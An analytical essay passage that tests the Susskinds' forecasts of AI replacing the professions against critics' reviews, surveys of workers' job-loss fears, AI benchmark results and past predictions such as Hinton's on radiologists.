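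The Society for Computers and Law's 2015 reviewer thought the Susskinds might be "unduly pessimistic" about some professionals because clients don't always want the best advice. Most of his friends with small businesses had heard from a tax adviser that they must not do something, even though it would save them £500 and nobody was likely to notice. He observed that the clergy had survived centuries in which the people paying them could read the rules for themselves. Richard Susskind could reply that readers of a printed book still have to apply the rules to their own lives, whereas an AI system can do it for them. The reviewer wasn't very reassured, and suspected that the professions as we know them would end "quite soon".

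The psychologist Howard Gardner found the case for disruption convincing but argued in The Good Project's *Revisiting the Arguments of Richard and Daniel Susskind* that new professions could form around managing data, algorithms and privacy. The Susskinds partly agree. They list 13 new roles for future professionals but doubt that people trained in the old ways will adapt well enough to fill them.

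### Forecasts without dates

The Susskinds expect professionals to move into different work in the medium run, rather than mass unemployment. A 58-year-old surgeon who thinks her job will last until she retires may therefore hold a view consistent with theirs. Whether she is mistaken depends on the period she has in mind.

The Susskinds have been vague about when the larger change will come. Jotwell's reviewer, who thinks Richard Susskind is on the right track, found them "elusive" on timing and was still waiting for conclusive examples. In a newspaper article, they expected most professionals to be replaced "within decades". The Law Society Gazette's *How to Think About AI* defends Susskind's earlier forecast of the end of lawyers by pointing out that it came with a large question mark. When the Susskinds wrote that machines "might be better placed" than people to do whatever new work arises,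 Pasquale answered that the opposite might be true, and nobody can test either statement.

When a sceptic accused of technological myopia points to a fault in today's systems, Susskind can always reply that a later system will fix it. Unless he gives a date, no failure can count against him. A sceptic who says that machines will *never* do her job can't prove it by pointing to failures, however many there are, and a single success would refute her.

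In her 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near-future. If she is right, a forecast about "AI" would be hard to test even if it gave a date. Susskind has a reasonable answer, because he defines artificial general intelligence by whether systems match human performance, however they work.

Some forecasters do give dates. *'Autocomplete on steroids'* (Robbie, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted in early 2026 that legal work could be fully automated within 18 months, and that many lawyers rejected this. His prediction can be checked by late 2027. Susskind expects generative AI to be reliable "for most practical purposes" in the early 2030s, though people could disagree about whether it has met that standard. His claim about the human in the loop is easier to test,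 because researchers can compare how a system performs on the same cases with and without a lawyer checking it.

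## What surveys, past forecasts and AI's performance show

Pollsters now regularly ask workers how AI will affect jobs in general and how it will affect their own. The difference between the answers is the *self-other gap*, and it is large in most American surveys. It is harder to show that the gap reflects a mistake, or that professionals are especially prone to it.

### How large the gap is

The closest comparison comes from the Philadelphia Fed, a regional bank in the US central banking system. In *It's You, Not Me* (2026), Tom Akana describes a survey of 2,632 employed Americans, conducted between late December 2025 and mid-January 2026. Asked about two similarly worded statements, 62.9 percent agreed that AI "is affecting the job market overall", but only 27 percent agreed that it "is affecting my personal job and career opportunities".

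The table gives net agreement for some of the groups, meaning the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Group | Own job | Job market | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | −20.0 | +49.9 | 69.9 |
| Senior executives | +5.1 | +46.1 | 41.0 |
| Information, professional and business services | +7.0 | +58.5 | 51.5 |
| Postgraduate degree | +1.0 | +60.8 | 59.8 |
| Education and health services | −25.7 | +52.3 | 78.0 |
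| Construction | −41.3 | +39.5 | 80.8 |

Both statements are about the present, so they can't show what people expect. Both can also be true, because AI could affect the job market without affecting most jobs.

Surveys about the future also show a gap between general pessimism and personal worry. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70 percent of 1,397 American adults thought AI would probably reduce the number of job opportunities. Among the 800 with jobs, 30 percent were at least somewhat concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. The figures a year earlier were 56 and 21 percent, so general pessimism rose 14 points while personal worry rose nine. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a similar increase in personal worry from the polling company Gallup, up seven points in a year to 27 percent.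 But the first Quinnipiac question measured a prediction and the second measured a feeling, and a worker close to retirement might expect her job to disappear without being concerned.

People also exempt themselves from changes they expect in their own industry. Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026), in *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed American household heads in December 2025 for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Ten percent were worried about losing their own job to AI, but 60 percent expected AI to cause layoffs or shrink the workforce in their industry. The figures were 3 and 65 percent in trade, manufacturing and transport. This attitude is closer to "not me" than to "not us", and unfamiliarity with other fields can't explain it, because these workers were judging their own industry. Many of them may still be right on both counts, since a few layoffs would be enough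 to confirm the prediction about their industry.

Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in four countries for *What is Work For?*. British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, but the pattern was reversed in Denmark and especially in India. Jacobs built the two scores from different questions, and the one for society included national politics, so comparing them is imprecise. Even so, the reversal makes it hard to treat self-exemption as a fixed habit.

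### When a gap is a mistake

Suppose an economy has ten occupations of equal size, AI will transform two of them, and everyone correctly expects it to transform some jobs. If only workers in those two occupations expect their own work to change, a survey will show an 80-point gap between the 100 percent who expect change somewhere and the 20 percent who expect it in their own work, even though nobody is wrong. If workers in all ten occupations say "not us", the gap will be 100 points, and those in the two affected occupations will be wrong.

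Even those two groups may have been reasonable. If nobody can tell in advance which two of the ten occupations AI will transform, each has a 20 percent chance, and "probably not us" is the sensible answer for all ten. A group is biased only if it discounts evidence that its own chance is higher. But if AI will transform seven of the ten, most people should answer "probably us". So a gap alone can't show who is mistaken.

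The answers to an older survey look more like overconfidence. In 2015 the Pew Research Center asked 2,001 American adults whether, within 50 years, robots and computers would do much of the work that humans then did (Smith 2016, *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation*). Sixty-five percent said they definitely or probably would. Yet of the 1,100 respondents with jobs, 80 percent thought their own job would definitely or probably still exist "in its current form", and 18 percent thought it wouldn't. These answers are consistent if machines transform about a fifth of jobs, but "much of the work" seems to mean more than that. Fifty years is also a long time for any job to stay the same. Still, the predictions run to 2065, so we can't yet tell whether they were right.

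Asking workers for a probability avoids part of the problem, because they no longer have to choose between "us" and "not us". *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent, so on average these workers saw AI as a risk to their own jobs as well as other people's. If AI takes far fewer than one in five of their jobs by March 2028, they will have been too pessimistic about themselves.

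### Professionals and everyone else

Most of the evidence suggests that professionals, the subject of Susskind's claim, exempt themselves less than other workers do. In the Philadelphia survey, the gap was smaller than average among people with postgraduate degrees and in professional services. Jacobs found that 40 percent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. In the Boston survey, nobody with a professional degree or doctorate was worried about losing their job to AI in 2024. A year later, 11 percent of people with professional degrees and 14 percent of those with doctorates were worried.

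This may be a recent change. In Pew's 2015 survey, 82 percent of professionals expected their job to survive in its current form, compared with 73 percent of managers. But manual workers were as confident as professionals, so even then this confidence wasn't unique to experts. The education and health category, where the Philadelphia gap was 78 points, fits Susskind's description better, but it includes care assistants and school secretaries as well as doctors and teachers.

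None of these surveys asked members of one profession about another. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) came much closer in *Beliefs about Bots*. They asked 1,736 respondents in German tax firms, 98 percent of them tax advisers, what share of the core tasks in four occupations machines could already do. They compared the answers with estimates from the research institute of Germany's employment agency.

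| Occupation | Institute's estimate | Respondents who guessed lower |
|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% |

Nearly all the advisers underestimated their own occupation by this standard, but they also underestimated the other three. The figure for clerks means little, because any answer below 100 percent counted as too low. The advisers were somewhat more likely to guess too low for themselves than for auditors, who are the best comparison. This suggests some self-exemption, but the effect is small compared with the general underestimation.

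The researchers then showed some respondents the institute's figures. Those who saw all four raised their estimates by 13.1 points for clerks, 9.1 for advisers and 9.3 for auditors. The advisers thus raised their estimates almost as much for their own work as for that of auditors, who have similar status. They seem to have protected senior work in general more than their own in particular. The institute's figures are also questionable because they count every core task equally and measure only whether a machine could do it.

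In *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of Portuguese doctors, 76.3 percent agreed that AI would revolutionise medicine, and a somewhat smaller majority, 63.2 percent, agreed that it would revolutionise their own specialty. *Computerization and the future of primary care*, a 2018 survey of British general practitioners, found that expectations varied by task. About 80 percent expected technology to take over their paperwork, and 53 percent thought it likely to replace them in making prognoses. But most doubted that it could replace them in diagnosis, and 94 percent doubted that it could match their empathy.

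Lawyers expect AI to change their field but eliminate few roles. In a survey by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), 72 percent of legal respondents expected only a small number of roles to disappear and another 19 percent expected no losses. Lerner (2026), in *Threat Or Opportunity*, reports that both junior and senior lawyers thought AI could take over work that juniors usually do. The seniors' view resembles what Susskind noticed in 2008, when expensive lawyers expected technology to affect the cheaper ones, but the juniors were describing their own work.

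Confidence also varies with experience of AI. Hartley and colleagues found that people who used AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it at 25 percent, compared with 18 percent among people who didn't. Each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher, even among people in the same broad occupation. This fits Susskind's complaint about critics who have never tried the systems they dismiss, although people with easily automated jobs may also use AI more. But experience doesn't always alarm people. Bracha and colleagues estimated that workers who were neutral about whether AI made them more productive had a 21 percent chance of fearing for their job, compared with about 6 percent for those who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed.

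### Judging AI by its current limits

The evidence for technological myopia is stronger. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation, is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

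An architect who concluded from the first result that agents would be useless for years would have been wrong within 13 months, and myopic by both of Susskind's definitions. The agent with the newer score still fell short on more than half the projects, and two other leading models scored about 21 percent in Anthropic's table. Freelance projects also come with a written brief, whereas an architect may spend weeks helping a client decide what to build.

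AI specialists can make this mistake too, as Susskind did about chess. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked 200 AI researchers, 101 roboticists and more than 500 readers of a news site when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, and the median reader by 2039. Less than six years before ChatGPT appeared, Walsh concluded that the public might need to lower its expectations, partly because machines still struggled with natural language.

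That argument is still unsettled, because machines can't do the work of most professions. But progress since 2017 has favoured the earlier date, and the people who knew the technology best were the more cautious. This counts against the view that insiders judge best. Knowing exactly what a machine can't do may lead people to expect it to keep failing.

Tests on legal work show real gains from AI, although published results soon become outdated. For *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned 127 law students to do legal tasks with or without AI. AI raised productivity on most of the tasks, in some cases by more than 100 percent, but one of the two systems they tested also invented some of its material. Both systems were from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what the systems of late 2026 can do. The study also tested AI only as an aid to people, so it doesn't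 show how well AI would do alone.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

People can also overestimate AI. In their 2017 lecture, Susskind and Susskind said that most advanced economies expected driverless vehicles to "dominate the driving of trucks and cars" by the mid-2020s. It is now the end of 2026, and people still do almost all the driving. Richard Susskind attributed the date to others, but he used it as evidence of how fast things were moving and gave no sign of doubting it. He was right to add that economists had once thought driverless cars unimaginable, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

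Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a bolder forecast in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods have passed. In a 2025 article for the magazine *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa reported that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015.

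Hinton made the opposite mistake to technological myopia when he saw a machine getting better at reading scans and drew a conclusion about the radiologist's whole job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. A student who followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have missed a well-paid career. A radiologist who said "not us" at the time would have been right for at least a decade, whatever her reasons.

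### From tasks to jobs

A machine's success at a task doesn't determine what happens to the people who do it. The 111 respondents to Times Higher Education's *The THE-Microsoft survey on AI* (2019), mostly computer scientists and only 15 of them university leaders, made this distinction about their own work. About half thought AI would be able to generate scientific hypotheses as well as humans, but 72 percent expected no fall in demand even for research assistants over the next 20 years, and 94 percent thought AI would increase employers' demand for graduates. These respondents weren't myopic about the technology, though they may have been too hopeful about universities.

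So far, the employment figures support their view. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out large losses. They mention other studies that found losses among young and entry-level workers. *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* describes the sociologist Jeff Dixon's August 2026 survey of 1,250 American workers, in which only small percentages reported that AI had changed their job situation (Fortune, 2026). Large employers show early signs of a different pattern. Gallup found that in organisations with at least 10,000 people, 33 percent of employees reported cuts where the organisation had adopted AI, compared with 23 percent where it hadn't. AI may not be the cause, since companies that are already cutting costs may also be quicker to adopt it.

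Lawyers were doing well when the most recent AI systems arrived. The National Association for Law Placement found that 93.4 percent of Americans who graduated from law school in 2024 had jobs about ten months later, the highest rate it had recorded, and that their median salary was $95,000. The median for all American lawyers was $151,160 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures are evidence against the prediction that earlier AI would shrink the profession quickly, but they are weak evidence about the effects of the 2026 systems, which firms have had only months to adopt.

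Rose reports Susskind's forecast that most generative AI systems will need no human supervision by the early 2030s. This is still untested, but there is some early evidence that a human in the loop can make the results worse, as he also expects. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without help from GPT-4. Those with help scored 76 percent and those without scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, so it also did better than the doctors who used it. But the researchers had already selected and written down the relevant facts, which is part of a doctor's work in a clinic. To confirm Susskind's forecast, a system would have to do as well with real patients or clients who leave things out, without anyone checking its work.
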